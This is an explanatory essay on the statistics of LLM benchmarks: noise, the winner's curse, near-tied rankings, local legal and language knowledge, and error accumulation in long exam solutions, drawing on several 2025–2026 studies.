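A benchmark score is an average over one sample of questions, and a different sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. If a model answers a proportion p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error, or typical size of this chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n).

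A score of 55% on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam has a standard error of 1.0 percentage points. The standard error is 1.8 points for a score of 93% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, and 4.4 points for a score of 90% on a 46-question mathematics paper like the CSAT's. When two models answer the same questions, part of the error cancels out, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Still, a one-point lead on GPQA Diamond amounts to two questions.

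A model's mark on this year's exam paper is the mark it actually got, so chance variation matters only when someone uses that mark, or a leaderboard, to predict how the model will do on another paper.

Noise also lowers correlations. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models. Chance errors on two separate tests don't rise and fall together, so they widen the spread of both sets of scores without adding to what the tests share. As a result,

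observed r = true r × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other).

Suppose the true scores of some leading models have a standard deviation of 2 points on GPQA Diamond and 4 points on the 46-question paper. With the standard errors above, the reliabilities are 4 / (4 + 3.3), or 0.55, and 16 / (16 + 19.6), or 0.45. A true correlation of 0.8 would then fall to about 0.40. If the standard deviation were instead 20 points on both tests, the same standard errors would reduce the correlation only to about 0.78.

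So a weak correlation among leading models doesn't prove that an examination tests something the leaderboard doesn't measure. In the example, two equally good versions of the 46-question paper would correlate at only 0.45.

Short tests tend to rank models differently from other tests. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 models on 15 benchmarks and calculated each benchmark's average Kendall's tau with the others in its field. The averages ranged from 0.52 for AIME 2024 to 0.79 for ARC, a set of school science questions, with MMLU-Pro at 0.65. A tau of 0.52 means that about a quarter of the pairs of models were ranked in opposite orders, even though the models should have been fairly easy to rank because they ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. This is probably partly because an AIME paper has only 15 questions.

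### The winner's curse

Ten equally good models might each answer 75% of a certain kind of question correctly in the long run. On a 500-question test, each model's score would have a standard error of 1.9 points. If their errors are independent, the luckiest model will score about 78% on average and top the leaderboard, but its luck won't carry over to an examination. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

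In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how far the published top score was too high on 14 benchmarks of coding, customer service, instruction following and chat. They drew thousands of smaller random sets of tasks from each benchmark and re-ranked the models on each set. The winner on a set usually scores higher there than on the whole benchmark. Their estimate is the average of this excess, scaled down to allow for the extra noise in smaller sets.

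On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 entries shared first place at 79.2%, or 78.3% after correction. The two leaders finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redrawn rankings, and the third-placed entry did so in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a top tier and could not determine their order from the benchmark. The record score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

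The correction lowered the leading model's score on each of the 14 benchmarks by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. The largest drop, from 86.8% to 82.9%, was on LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has only 50 tasks. On that test, 19 of 81 models shared the top tier. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of tasks.

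Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on one half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The leader's first score was off by an average of 2.38 points across benchmarks, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73 points. On a customer-service test for telecoms, one of the seven models had a clear enough lead to stand alone in the top tier.

None of the 14 benchmarks is an academic examination, but the same arithmetic applies to any test that ranks many similar models on few questions. A newspaper selects a winner in the same way when it tests eight chatbots on one entrance exam, usually with fewer than 50 questions, and names the top scorer in the headline.

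### Near ties

Xu and colleagues corrected only for chance in which tasks were drawn. An examination also has a different mix of questions from a benchmark. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) studied what happens to close rankings when the mix changes.

They used the answers that large collections of openly available models gave to each question in five benchmarks. They first estimated how much each question favoured some model families, such as Qwen or Llama, beyond what the models' abilities would suggest. They then kept the half of the questions with the smallest family effects, while preserving the balance of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again. They chose the questions using models from one group of developers and ranked models from another group. For comparison, they also ranked the models on 1,000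 random sets of questions with the same size and balance.

The table shows how often two models from different families swapped places when their original scores were within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Tau between the full and reduced rankings | Near-tied pairs that swapped | Swaps with random selections (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 0.915 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
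| MMLU | 0.930 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.948 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.900 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, tau was 0.924 even though close pairs of models reversed order roughly half the time. Most pairs are far apart, so they dominate the overall figure. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs swapped.

WinoGrande is an exception, since changing the mix of questions caused no more swaps than simply shortening the test. But even there, a random selection of questions reversed about a third of the near ties. Zheng and Yang's result suggests that a one-point lead means little. They don't argue that their reduced tests are better than the originals, and no family gained consistently across the benchmarks. An examination with its own syllabus changes the mix of questions much more than dropping half of a benchmark does, so close leaderboard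 positions are probably at least as unreliable for predicting how models will rank on the examination.

### Averages over subjects

Two overall rankings can match perfectly even when one test poorly predicts results in individual subjects on the other. *YourBench* (2025) describes software that uses language models to write test questions from a user's documents. To check it, the developers took seven MMLU subjects, including astronomy and anatomy, and generated a new multiple-choice test for each from a few Wikipedia pages. They then gave eight models both the original and the synthetic questions. The whole exercise cost less than $15.

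The models' average scores ranked in the same order on both versions, with a correlation of 0.96. (The paper mentions eight models but only seven data points for this calculation.) Across the 56 model-subject pairs, the correlation was 0.38, so a model's score in an MMLU subject accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores on the synthetic versions.

The figure of 0.38 doesn't show that the synthetic tests ranked the models wrongly within subjects, because it pools all the subjects. Suppose two models score 80 and 70 in astronomy and 60 and 50 in anatomy on the original test. The new version has harder astronomy questions and easier anatomy questions, and the models score 50 and 40 in astronomy and 70 and 60 in anatomy. The same model leads by 10 points in both subjects on both tests, but the correlation over the four pairs of scores is −0.6.

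So the low figure could come from shifts in difficulty between subjects, changes in the order of models within them, noise, or a mixture of these. It does show that a model's score in a subject on one test poorly predicted the level of its score in the same subject on another. This is reason enough to doubt an anatomy mark inferred from MMLU, even though the questions have the same format. Averaging over seven subjects removes much of this variation, so the variation doesn't show up in the overall ranking.

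### What five or eight models can show

Ideally, researchers would give dozens of current models both a leaderboard test and a marked examination. But marking is expensive, so comparisons with tasks outside the usual benchmarks often involve very few models.

*Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (Chuang, Mody and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on finding items such as medications and diagnoses in 1,000 dental notes that dentists had annotated. For the eight models with published leaderboard scores, rankings on the task correlated with rankings on MMLU (tau = 0.64) and on IFEval, a test of following instructions (tau = 0.57). The MMLU correlation was statistically significant, but the IFEval correlation narrowly missed significance (p ≈ 0.06).

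The two results differ by only one pair of models. Eight models make 28 pairs. A tau of 0.64 means that the rankings agreed on 23 pairs and disagreed on five, and a tau of 0.57 means that they agreed on 22 and disagreed on six.

*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dialogue games in 30 languages, including the 24 official EU languages. In one game, a model describes a word without using forbidden words. The comparison with leaderboards covers only the English scores of five models. Tau between those scores and Arena's ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.40 for GPQA Diamond, 0.20 for Humanity's Last Exam and 0.00 for BrowseComp, a test of searching the web.

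The four values appear to decline smoothly as the tests become less like conversation, and Hakimov and colleagues read them that way, although they call the figures descriptive rather than significant. Five models make ten pairs, so the values correspond to eight, seven, six and five pairs in agreement. If the game results were unrelated to Arena's ratings, a tau of 0.60 or more would still occur by chance about 12% of the time.

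A few models are too small a sample to measure a correlation precisely. If eight models show a correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.2 to 0.96. With five models, it runs from about −0.3 to 0.99. A correlation from so few models is therefore weak evidence, whether it is high or low.

A large reversal can still be informative if the gap is far beyond the noise. Nemotron-3-Ultra, an open model from Nvidia, came third of the five in the English games but stood 91st on Arena. Hakimov and colleagues suggest that it plays reliably but isn't a model people like to chat with. One such case shows that a low position on a general-purpose leaderboard doesn't rule out a good result on a particular task, though it can't show how often that happens.

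The dental study also tried an alternative to leaderboards. Each model wrote its own instructions for the task and did a trial run on examples from a separate set of 200 annotated notes. For ten models, the ranking from these trials had a tau of 0.82 with the final ranking. The comparison with MMLU is not quite fair, because it involves two extra models and the trials used the same kind of notes as the final test. But that similarity also makes a trial useful. The nearest equivalent for an examination is to run the candidate models on enough past papers to bring the standard error below the differences that matter.

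## Syllabus content and local knowledge

Past exam papers are good predictors partly because they share a syllabus with the next exam, while a general benchmark shares only some of it. In *TW-LegalBench*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models an inheritance question from an official Taiwanese examination. A widowed parent with two sons gives one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other the same amount to open a business, then dies leaving 3 million in cash. Candidates have to work out how much the son who was given money to study inherits.

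The right answer is 2.25 million, but eleven models answered 1.5 million and two answered 0.75 million. Taiwan's Civil Code treats the money for the business as an advance on the inheritance, but not the money for study, so the brothers divide 4.5 million between them. Even a model that is good at mathematics will get the wrong answer if it doesn't know this rule.

### How a general test can predict a local one

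A general test and an examination can share content, such as Newton's laws or the anatomy of the heart, and skills, such as reading the language, calculating and following an argument. Where a syllabus includes material that the general test doesn't cover, the prediction depends on those skills and on the model's general knowledge. Models with more general knowledge also tend to know more about any particular place, though this connection is looser.

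We can estimate how much this looser connection matters. Suppose that a fraction w of an examination depends on local material, and that the general test perfectly measures ability on the rest. Suppose also that models' scores on the two parts have the same spread and a correlation of c. The correlation between the general test and the whole examination is then

r = (1 − w + wc) / √((1 − w)² + w² + 2w(1 − w)c).

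| Local share of the examination | c = 0.9 | c = 0.5 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.24 |

A general test can rank models well even on an examination that covers mostly local material, as long as models with more general knowledge also have more local knowledge. Their marks can still be much lower than they would be on shared material alone. If models average 90% on shared material and 60% on local material, they will average 75% on an examination split equally between the two, however strongly general and local knowledge are correlated.

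### Seven native tests in five languages

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, tested how well a translated general benchmark can substitute for tests written in the local language. They ran 29 models on MMLU questions that DeepL had translated into Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian, about 2,800 per language, and compared the scores with the models' scores on seven native tests.

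One test used 545 multiple-choice questions from Swedish examinations: 340 from licensing examinations for physicians, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists, 125 from a mathematics and physics test, and 80 from the general university entrance test. Another used questions from official Estonian school examinations. The test that relied most on local knowledge consisted of questions about Swedish people and events, and it was the only one without answer options.

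GPT-5.2 labeled each question as local if it depended on knowledge of a particular culture or region. Its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators on 90.6% of a 500-question sample, and it overstated local content more often than it understated it.

| Native test | Questions | Local questions | Tau with translated MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing examinations | 545 | 14% | 0.89 |
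| Estonian school examinations | 1,614 | 45% | 0.88 |
| Lithuanian examination questions | 534 | 69% | 0.87 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 3,600 | 86% | 0.85 |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 668 | 95% | 0.82 |
| Other Estonian examination questions | 224 | 17% | 0.72 |
| Facts about Sweden | 1,292 | 98% | 0.51 |

Excluding ties, the Swedish examinations ranked about 19 in 20 pairs of models in the same order as the translated MMLU, while the test of facts about Sweden did so for about three in four. Agreement mostly falls as the share of local questions rises, but slowly, as the calculation above would suggest if c is high. The second Estonian set is an exception, with few local questions but the second-lowest tau. Thellmann and colleagues suggest that its small size may be one reason.

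### Does the general score add anything?

A high tau might mean only that large models beat small ones on every test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated MMLU score helps to predict a native score once a model's size and its skill in the language are known. They fitted two equations to the 29 models' scores on each native test:

native score = a + b₁ × log(size) + b₂ × reading score

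native score = a + b₁ × log(size) + b₂ × reading score + b₃ × translated MMLU score

Size is the number of parameters. The reading score comes from Belebele, a reading comprehension test available in all five languages. For each equation they calculated R², the share of the variation in native scores that the equation accounts for. Adding a term to an equation can't lower R², so they also tested whether it rose by more than chance would explain.

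Adding MMLU raised R² on the Swedish examinations from 0.856 to 0.984, a gain of 0.128 (95% interval 0.038 to 0.253). On the facts about Sweden, R² rose only from 0.353 to 0.388, which was not statistically significant. A gain at least that large would occur about 24% of the time if MMLU added nothing.

The raw gains in R² are hard to compare because the amount of variation the first equation leaves unexplained differs greatly across examinations. On the Estonian school examinations, its R² was already 0.954, so the gain could not exceed 0.046. Dividing each gain by the unexplained variation gives a fairer comparison.

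| Native test | R² without MMLU | R² with MMLU | Share of the remaining variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish examinations | 0.856 | 0.984 | 89% |
| Lithuanian examination questions | 0.890 | 0.965 | 69% |
| Norwegian quiz | 0.934 | 0.975 | 62% |
| Estonian school examinations | 0.954 | 0.979 | 53% |
| Other Estonian questions | 0.818 | 0.877 | 32% |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.951 | 0.960 | 18% |
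| Facts about Sweden | 0.353 | 0.388 | 5% |

The first four results stayed significant when the researchers left out each of the 17 model families in turn. The Danish result lost significance when they left out Cohere, Llama or Qwen, and the result for the smaller Estonian set lost significance when they left out Qwen.

This is good evidence that general benchmarks predict exam results where the curriculum overlaps. About 85% of the Swedish questions plausibly matched an MMLU subject, and the general score explained almost all the variation in the models' results that size and reading skill did not. It explained more than half of that variation even on the Lithuanian questions and the Norwegian quiz, which mostly test local knowledge.

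The Danish and Swedish results at the bottom of the table probably have different causes. Model size and reading skill alone account for 95% of the variation on the Danish tests, so general ability predicts a model's knowledge of Danish civic life very well and MMLU adds little. No variable in the equations predicts much of the variation on the test of facts about Sweden. The facts may be too obscure to track general ability, or the lack of answer options may have changed what the test measures. Thellmann and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, because only this test was open-ended. The Swedish test is also not an examination, so its tau of 0.51 is weak evidence about how well a leaderboard would predict results on a real one.

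The high figures also have limitations. The models range from 0.36 billion to 123 billion parameters, and seven have 1.7 billion or fewer, so most pairs are easy to rank. The same five models led both the Swedish examinations and the translated MMLU, but only one was in the top three on both. This is the smallest overlap possible for two lists with the same top five, and an extreme case of the range restriction described earlier. The study also provides little evidence about today's strongest models, since MMLU no longer separates them. Its general benchmark was in the same language as the examinations, whereas most leaderboards test mainly in English.

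### A small model adapted to Greek

If language and local knowledge matter, further training on local text should move a model up the ranking. *Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) tested this with KriKri-8B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B adapted to Greek. It compared KriKri-8B with the original Llama and two larger general models, Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

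The questions came from entrance examinations for Greece's model and experimental schools and from the Panhellenic examinations for university entrance. Closed questions offered a choice of answers, structured questions required a short, exact response such as a missing word, and open-ended questions required a full answer. A single judge model, Gemma-3-27B, marked the open-ended answers against a reference answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1.

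| Paper and format | Questions | KriKri-8B | Llama-8B | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek language, school entrance, closed | 735 | 56.5 | 51.1 | 75.9 | 68.3 |
| Greek language, school entrance, structured | 57 | 21.7 | 7.1 | 35.3 | 30.4 |
| Greek language, school entrance, open-ended | 61 | 77.5 | 56.2 | 75.9 | 74.8 |
| Greek language, university entrance, closed | 30 | 96.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
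| Greek language, university entrance, open-ended | 42 | 82.0 | 56.6 | 82.0 | 79.9 |
| History, university entrance, open-ended | 54 | 69.0 | 44.4 | 66.2 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics, university entrance, open-ended | 95 | 61.5 | 19.5 | 91.6 | 93.4 |
| Chemistry, university entrance, open-ended | 123 | 55.3 | 23.2 | 84.5 | 88.5 |

Kyriazi and colleagues conclude that a small adapted model can outperform much larger ones in the humanities, but KriKri's wins were narrow. It beat Gemma by one mark out of 61 on the open-ended school entrance questions, and it answered 29 of the 30 closed university questions correctly (96.7%), compared with 26 for each of the larger models. On the largest Greek language set, with 735 closed questions, KriKri trailed Gemma by 19 points and Qwen by 12. These results suggest that it roughly matched the larger models on written answers in Greek language and history, which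 is still impressive for its size.

The larger models did much better in mathematics and science. A general ranking that put Gemma and Qwen first would have been correct for those subjects and overall, but of little use for choosing a model to write answers in Greek history.

Surprisingly, on the open-ended university questions, KriKri improved on the original Llama more in mathematics (42 points) than in Greek language (25 points). Calculus is the same in Greek as in English, so the extra training probably helped mainly by making the model better at reading questions and writing solutions in Greek. Some of the gain may also come from other parts of its tuning. Either way, an English mathematics score would be a poor guide to the marks that a model that writes Greek badly would get on a Greek exam.

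The open-ended marks should be read with some caution because they come from a single judge model, which belongs to the same family as one of the candidates. Kyriazi and colleagues found it slightly lenient. In one case it gave Gemma-4-26B a quarter of the marks for an answer that misidentified what a pronoun in an ancient Greek text referred to. However, the same broad pattern appeared on the 2026 university papers, which the researchers kept out of the public dataset. On the open-ended questions in those papers, KriKri scored 57.3%, Gemma 73.0% and Qwen 75.1%.

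### Law

Most of the Swedish examination questions were medical. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) contrasts medicine, which deals with a mostly stable physical reality, with law, which varies by jurisdiction and changes over time. Swedish and American physicians need to know much the same anatomy, but lawyers in the two countries need different inheritance rules. The required reasoning can differ too. Chen and colleagues point out that MMLU's law questions come largely from the common-law tradition, in which lawyers compare a case with earlier ones. Taiwanese candidates mostly apply the wording of statutes.

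*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collects questions from 340 law examinations at the University of Zurich. Models scored lower on Swiss law than on international law or on general courses such as legal history and philosophy. Language may explain part of the gap, because models also did worse in German than in English, and 1,587 of the 1,596 open questions on Swiss law in the test set are in German. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because 377 of the 435 open questions from the general courses are also in German, and models did better on those. However, questions in legal history may also be easier.

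The Taiwanese data allow a cleaner comparison. Chen and colleagues gathered 16,493 multiple-choice questions from official examinations held between 2020 and 2024, all in the same language and format. About 92% concern a specific domestic law, and most of the rest cover general matters such as basic legal concepts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 13 models.

| Model | General legal concepts | Administrative law | All questions |
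|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 78.1 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.9 | 72.3 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 61.5 | 66.2 |
| Llama-Taiwan-70B | 74.4 | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 73.1 | 56.6 | 60.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.0 | 52.1 | 56.0 |

Administrative law consists of many obscure statutes that legislators often amend. All 13 models scored lower on it than on general concepts, by an average of 16 points. Some of that difference may reflect difficulty, since many of the general questions come from entry-level examinations. The ranking hardly changed, as only one of the 78 pairs of models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, swapped places (Kendall's tau = 0.97).

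That comparison is within one set of examinations, and predicting results from a general leaderboard is harder. Llama-Taiwan-70B, a model trained mainly on Traditional Chinese text, beat the general Llama-3.1-405B, which is almost six times its size, and the newer gpt-oss-120b. There were so many questions that the gaps of three and seven points are unlikely to be due to which ones came up. Local training still did not put the Taiwanese model first, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat it by nearly 18 points.

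Some reversals probably have little to do with local law. GPT-5.2 scored 73.9% on the Taiwanese questions, below the older GPT-5. On the open questions from Zurich, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 55.4 out of 100, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.4. Differences in settings or answer style could produce these gaps. The use of three judge models to mark the Zurich answers could also produce the gap there.

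Chen and colleagues also translated the 2024 questions into English and gave them to GPT-4o, whose average score stayed about the same. It improved on a law about officials' declarations of property, which draws on American legislation, and got worse on tax codes and other areas with thresholds specific to Taiwan. For that model, at least, the main obstacle was the law rather than the language.

On Taiwan's essay questions, five of the 13 models reached the standard for admission as a lawyer, and none reached the standard for judges and prosecutors. The two examinations use the same questions with different weights, but the one for judges and prosecutors has a much higher pass mark. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the models' essays, while people marked the human candidates' essays, so the comparison with the pass marks is approximate. The newest model in the study dates from December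 2025, and current models would probably do better.

Local content is a smaller obstacle for the strongest models on school examinations. The two models that got full marks on South Korea's latest CSAT answered papers that included Korean history, and school history is widely taught and written about. The 290 Taiwanese questions that all 13 models got wrong covered 149 different statutes, including the one establishing the National Palace Museum. Gaps in local knowledge are more likely to persist in such material, which few people write about.

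A model doesn't always have to remember such rules. In tests on Thai law, *NitiBench+* (2026) found that showing models any relevant legal text raised their scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points out of 10. A judge model did the marking, and the questions draw on court decisions, so the gain may be a different size in an examination. But if students may bring a statute book, a trial that gives the model no legal text will probably underestimate the mark it could get.

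## Long solutions and accumulated errors

Like a gap in knowledge of local law, a single error in a long derivation can spoil an answer, and each step is another chance to make one. One physics problem in Gao and colleagues' *Classroom Final Exam* has two metal plates connected by a wire, with a slightly conducting material between them. Electric charge fills the material evenly at the start, and the student has to find the current in the wire. The 11-step reference solution expresses the current in terms of the electric field, gets the field from the charge and works out how quickly the charge decays. Two terms cancel at the end, so the current is zero. A student who drops a minus sign at the eighth step will add those terms instead and get a nonzero current.

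Short-form questions on electric fields or exponential decay can show whether a model knows the individual steps, but not how often it completes all 11 steps.

### The arithmetic of a long solution

Suppose that a solution has n steps, that a model gets each one right with probability p, and that its chance at one step doesn't depend on how the other steps went. The whole solution is then right with probability

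P(all steps right) = pⁿ.

The text-only problems in *Classroom Final Exam* average 10.7 steps. The table shows the formula's results for that length, and for shorter and longer solutions.

| Accuracy at each step | 5 steps | 10.7 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

A model that gets 90% of single steps right would fail two thirds of these problems. But pⁿ always rises with p, so if every model takes the same number of steps, the formula predicts lower scores on long solutions but the same ranking of models.

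Accumulated errors would also widen the gaps between models. Two models with step accuracies of 95% and 97% would solve 58% and 72% of the 10.7-step problems, so a long examination might separate models that are nearly tied on a saturated benchmark.

The ranking of two models can change if one takes more steps to solve the same problem. A model with 96% accuracy per step that takes 14 steps finishes correctly 56% of the time, while one with 95% accuracy per step that takes ten steps does so 60% of the time.

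This assumes that only the final answer counts. If an examiner gave one mark per step and did not penalize the consequences of earlier errors, a model with 90% step accuracy would average 90% of the marks, even though it reached the right final answer only a third of the time.

### Why real steps are not independent

Errors tend to cluster in the same problems, because some problems are harder for a model than others. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of its problems and 80% of the steps right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 90%, but it solves about 55% of the problems, compared with 32% if it were 90% accurate on every problem. It solves more because many of its errors fall in solutions that already contain one.

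Models can also correct their own mistakes. A model that makes errors at 10% of steps but corrects half of them does as well as one that gets 95% of steps right. Long model answers contain plenty of this self-checking. *VerifyBench* (2025), which collected such answers to about 4,000 university-level and competition questions, reports that their self-reflection and intermediate results make them hard for automatic checkers to mark.

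A problem also doesn't have a fixed number of steps. In the example with the plates, the set-up looks the same from either side, so the current can't have a preferred direction and must be zero. A student who notices the symmetry can skip nearly all of the derivation.

Other effects make long solutions harder than the formula suggests. Single-step tests usually specify the step, such as finding the field or differentiating an expression. In a full solution, the model has to choose each step itself, and a bad choice early on can make every correct calculation that follows useless. It also has to copy its earlier results accurately into later steps.

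So pⁿ is a baseline rather than a forecast. A model that does better than the formula predicts from its step accuracy probably makes errors in clusters or corrects many of them, while a model that does worse probably has trouble connecting one step to the next.

### How Classroom Final Exam works

*Classroom Final Exam* (February 2026) has 449 problems, 305 that are text only and 144 that need a figure. Gao and colleagues took them from examinations, quizzes and homework that university teachers had posted on public course pages, so some may be in models' training data. Teachers had used the problems repeatedly and supplied the reference solutions. More than two thirds of the text problems are in physics or mathematics, and the rest are in economics, electrical engineering, computer science and other subjects. The problems with figures are mostly in physics and engineering.

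Seventeen reviewers with at least a master's degree spent 945 hours on the collection. They threw out problems they judged too simple, confirmed that each answer was well defined, and checked the steps of each solution. For problems with figures, they also checked that the figure was needed to reach the answer. The collection leaves out multiple-choice, yes/no, and open-ended questions, and anything that requires an experiment.

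For each problem, people wrote down one or more answer variables, each with a name, a description, a type (a formula, a number or some other short answer) and a value. In one problem, a heavy block slides towards a wall, and a much lighter puck bounces back and forth between them, slowing the block a little each time. The answer variable is named x, its description is the minimum distance between the block and the wall, its type is a formula, and its value is L√(m/M), where L is the initial distance from the puck to the wall and m and M are the masses of the puck and the block.

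A small GPT model acts as the judge. It extracts a value for each variable from the answer and compares it with the reference, allowing for equivalent forms such as 100 cm for 1 m. An answer counts as correct only if every variable is right. If a question asks for two currents in a circuit and one of them is wrong, the answer scores zero.

| Model | Text problems (%) | Problems with figures (%) | All problems (%) |
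|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 48.6 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 48.6 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.2 | 43.8 | 48.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.8 | 36.8 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 48.5 | 45.1 | 47.4 |
| Grok 4 | 47.5 | 29.2 | 41.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.7 | 9.7 | 16.5 |

Requiring every variable to be right accounts for only a small part of the shortfall. When Gao and colleagues gave credit for each correct variable, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 59.7% to 66.0%, and most of the other leading models also gained six or seven points.

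The models scored here date from February 2026 or earlier. OpenTrain AI, a site that tracks the code behind research papers, dates the last change to the benchmark's code to the same month. Google and OpenAI have since released Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both would probably score well above 60%, so the figure is a poor guide to the performance a student with a current subscription would get.

### Checking the answers

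The low scores could have come from marking errors. To check, Gao and colleagues had experts mark Gemini 3 Flash's answers to the 305 text problems, then compared the experts' verdicts with the judge model's under three methods. The counts below are averages over repeated runs, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| What the judge model compared | Wrong answers it passed | Right answers it failed | Effect on the score |
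|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted values with reference values | 1.25 | 4.75 | −1.1 points |
| The whole answer with reference values | 8.5 | 1.5 | +2.3 points |
| The whole answer with the whole reference solution | 20.5 | 11 | +3.1 points |

The judge accepted about 20 wrong answers when it compared long answers with long solutions, and about one when it compared extracted values. Gao and colleagues give three likely reasons. A long answer may contain many correct statements before a wrong result. The judge has the reference solution alongside the answer and may match them on superficial similarities. Fluent explanations also make small errors in algebra easier to miss.

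The choice of marking method affects the overall score less than it affects the marks for individual answers, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. Even the worst method would have raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by only about three points. The adopted method is about one point too harsh. Marking errors therefore explain very little of the gap between 60% and full marks, at least if the judge treats other models' answers the same way.

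The method checks only the final values, so it can't show whether the working is sound. Checkers may need a separate test for that. *PRIME* (2026) uses problems from university textbooks and final examinations to measure how well checkers judge whether the working and the final answer agree.

### Where the solutions went wrong

Gao and colleagues then examined the problems Gemini 3 Flash had failed, of which 126 were text-only and about 70 included figures. The small GPT model split each reference solution into steps, each with a question and a short answer, and people corrected its output.

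In the first experiment, Gemini received the problem, the questions and correct answers for all the earlier steps, and the question for the next step. It tried each step eight times. On the text problems it got about 80% to 90% of the steps right, with little change from the beginning of a solution to the end. The pattern was similar on the problems with figures, with a few dips.

Ordinary errors at single steps seem enough to explain why Gemini failed most of these text problems, contrary to the paper's conclusion that single steps are not the main obstacle. The failed problems average 10.9 steps, so an accuracy of 80% to 90% per step means one or two errors per problem, and one is enough to make the answer wrong. If the steps are independent, the formula gives only a 9% to 32% chance of a right answer.

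An average of 85% could also describe two very different models. One makes occasional slips on any step and would often succeed on a second attempt. The other does most steps perfectly but lacks a specific skill or piece of knowledge, so nearly every problem it fails contains a step it can't do at all. The eight attempts at each step could distinguish the two, since slips would vary from one attempt to the next, but the published averages combine the attempts.

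In the second experiment, Gemini had to solve the whole problem with one of four kinds of help:

- the questions and answers for all steps up to a certain point;
- the questions for those steps without the answers;
- the question and answer for one step;
- the question for one step without its answer.

Answers helped much more than questions. One step with its answer helped almost as much as a long series of questions without answers, while one question alone helped little. Answers helped most, compared with questions alone, for steps in the middle of a solution, where a solver often has to combine several earlier results. These middle steps are also the most informative to examine, because the answer to the last step is the answer to the problem.

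Gao and colleagues infer that models struggle "to reliably derive and maintain correct intermediate states", meaning the values and expressions that later steps depend on. But the experiment doesn't separate deriving a result from maintaining it. A supplied answer would help both a model that couldn't work out the result and one that worked it out correctly but then copied it wrongly. The large gain from a single answer fits the idea that each failed problem has one or two steps that are too hard for the model. In that case, naming the hard step doesn't help much unless the model is also given its result.

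Examiners often give human candidates the same help. A question that begins "Show that the acceleration is 2.5 m/s²" lets a candidate who can't show it use the value in the next part. A model that fails one step on such a paper would lose a few marks, whereas in *Classroom Final Exam* it would lose the whole problem. Its score on the paper should therefore be closer to its accuracy on single steps.

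### Did errors accumulate?

If errors accumulate with length, models should fail long problems more often than short ones. An accuracy of 95% on each step gives a success rate of 58% over 10.7 steps, almost exactly Gemini 3 Flash's score on the text problems. The number of steps in a reference solution has a standard deviation of about four. With that spread and a constant step accuracy of 95%, the solutions to failed problems should average about two steps longer than those to solved problems.

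The failed text problems actually averaged 10.9 steps and the solved ones 10.6, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Length evidently had little to do with which text problems Gemini failed, so the model with equal, independent steps is wrong here. The kind of steps required probably mattered more than the number.

This is indirect evidence, because the number of steps depends on how finely someone divides the solution. Three lines of easy algebra can count as more steps than one difficult insight. Among the problems with figures, the failed ones were more than a step longer than the solved ones, so length may matter more there.

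Gao and colleagues also found that Gemini's own solutions were longer than the instructors', by 14% on the text problems and 18% on those with figures. They see the extra steps as extra chances to make mistakes. That is true of steps that later work depends on, but steps that check earlier results may prevent errors, and a count of steps doesn't distinguish between the two.

### What the low scores say about leaderboards

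Even the best model of early 2026 failed about two fifths of a selected set of difficult problems, so the results support a narrower claim than the one Gao and colleagues make about mastery of the curriculum.

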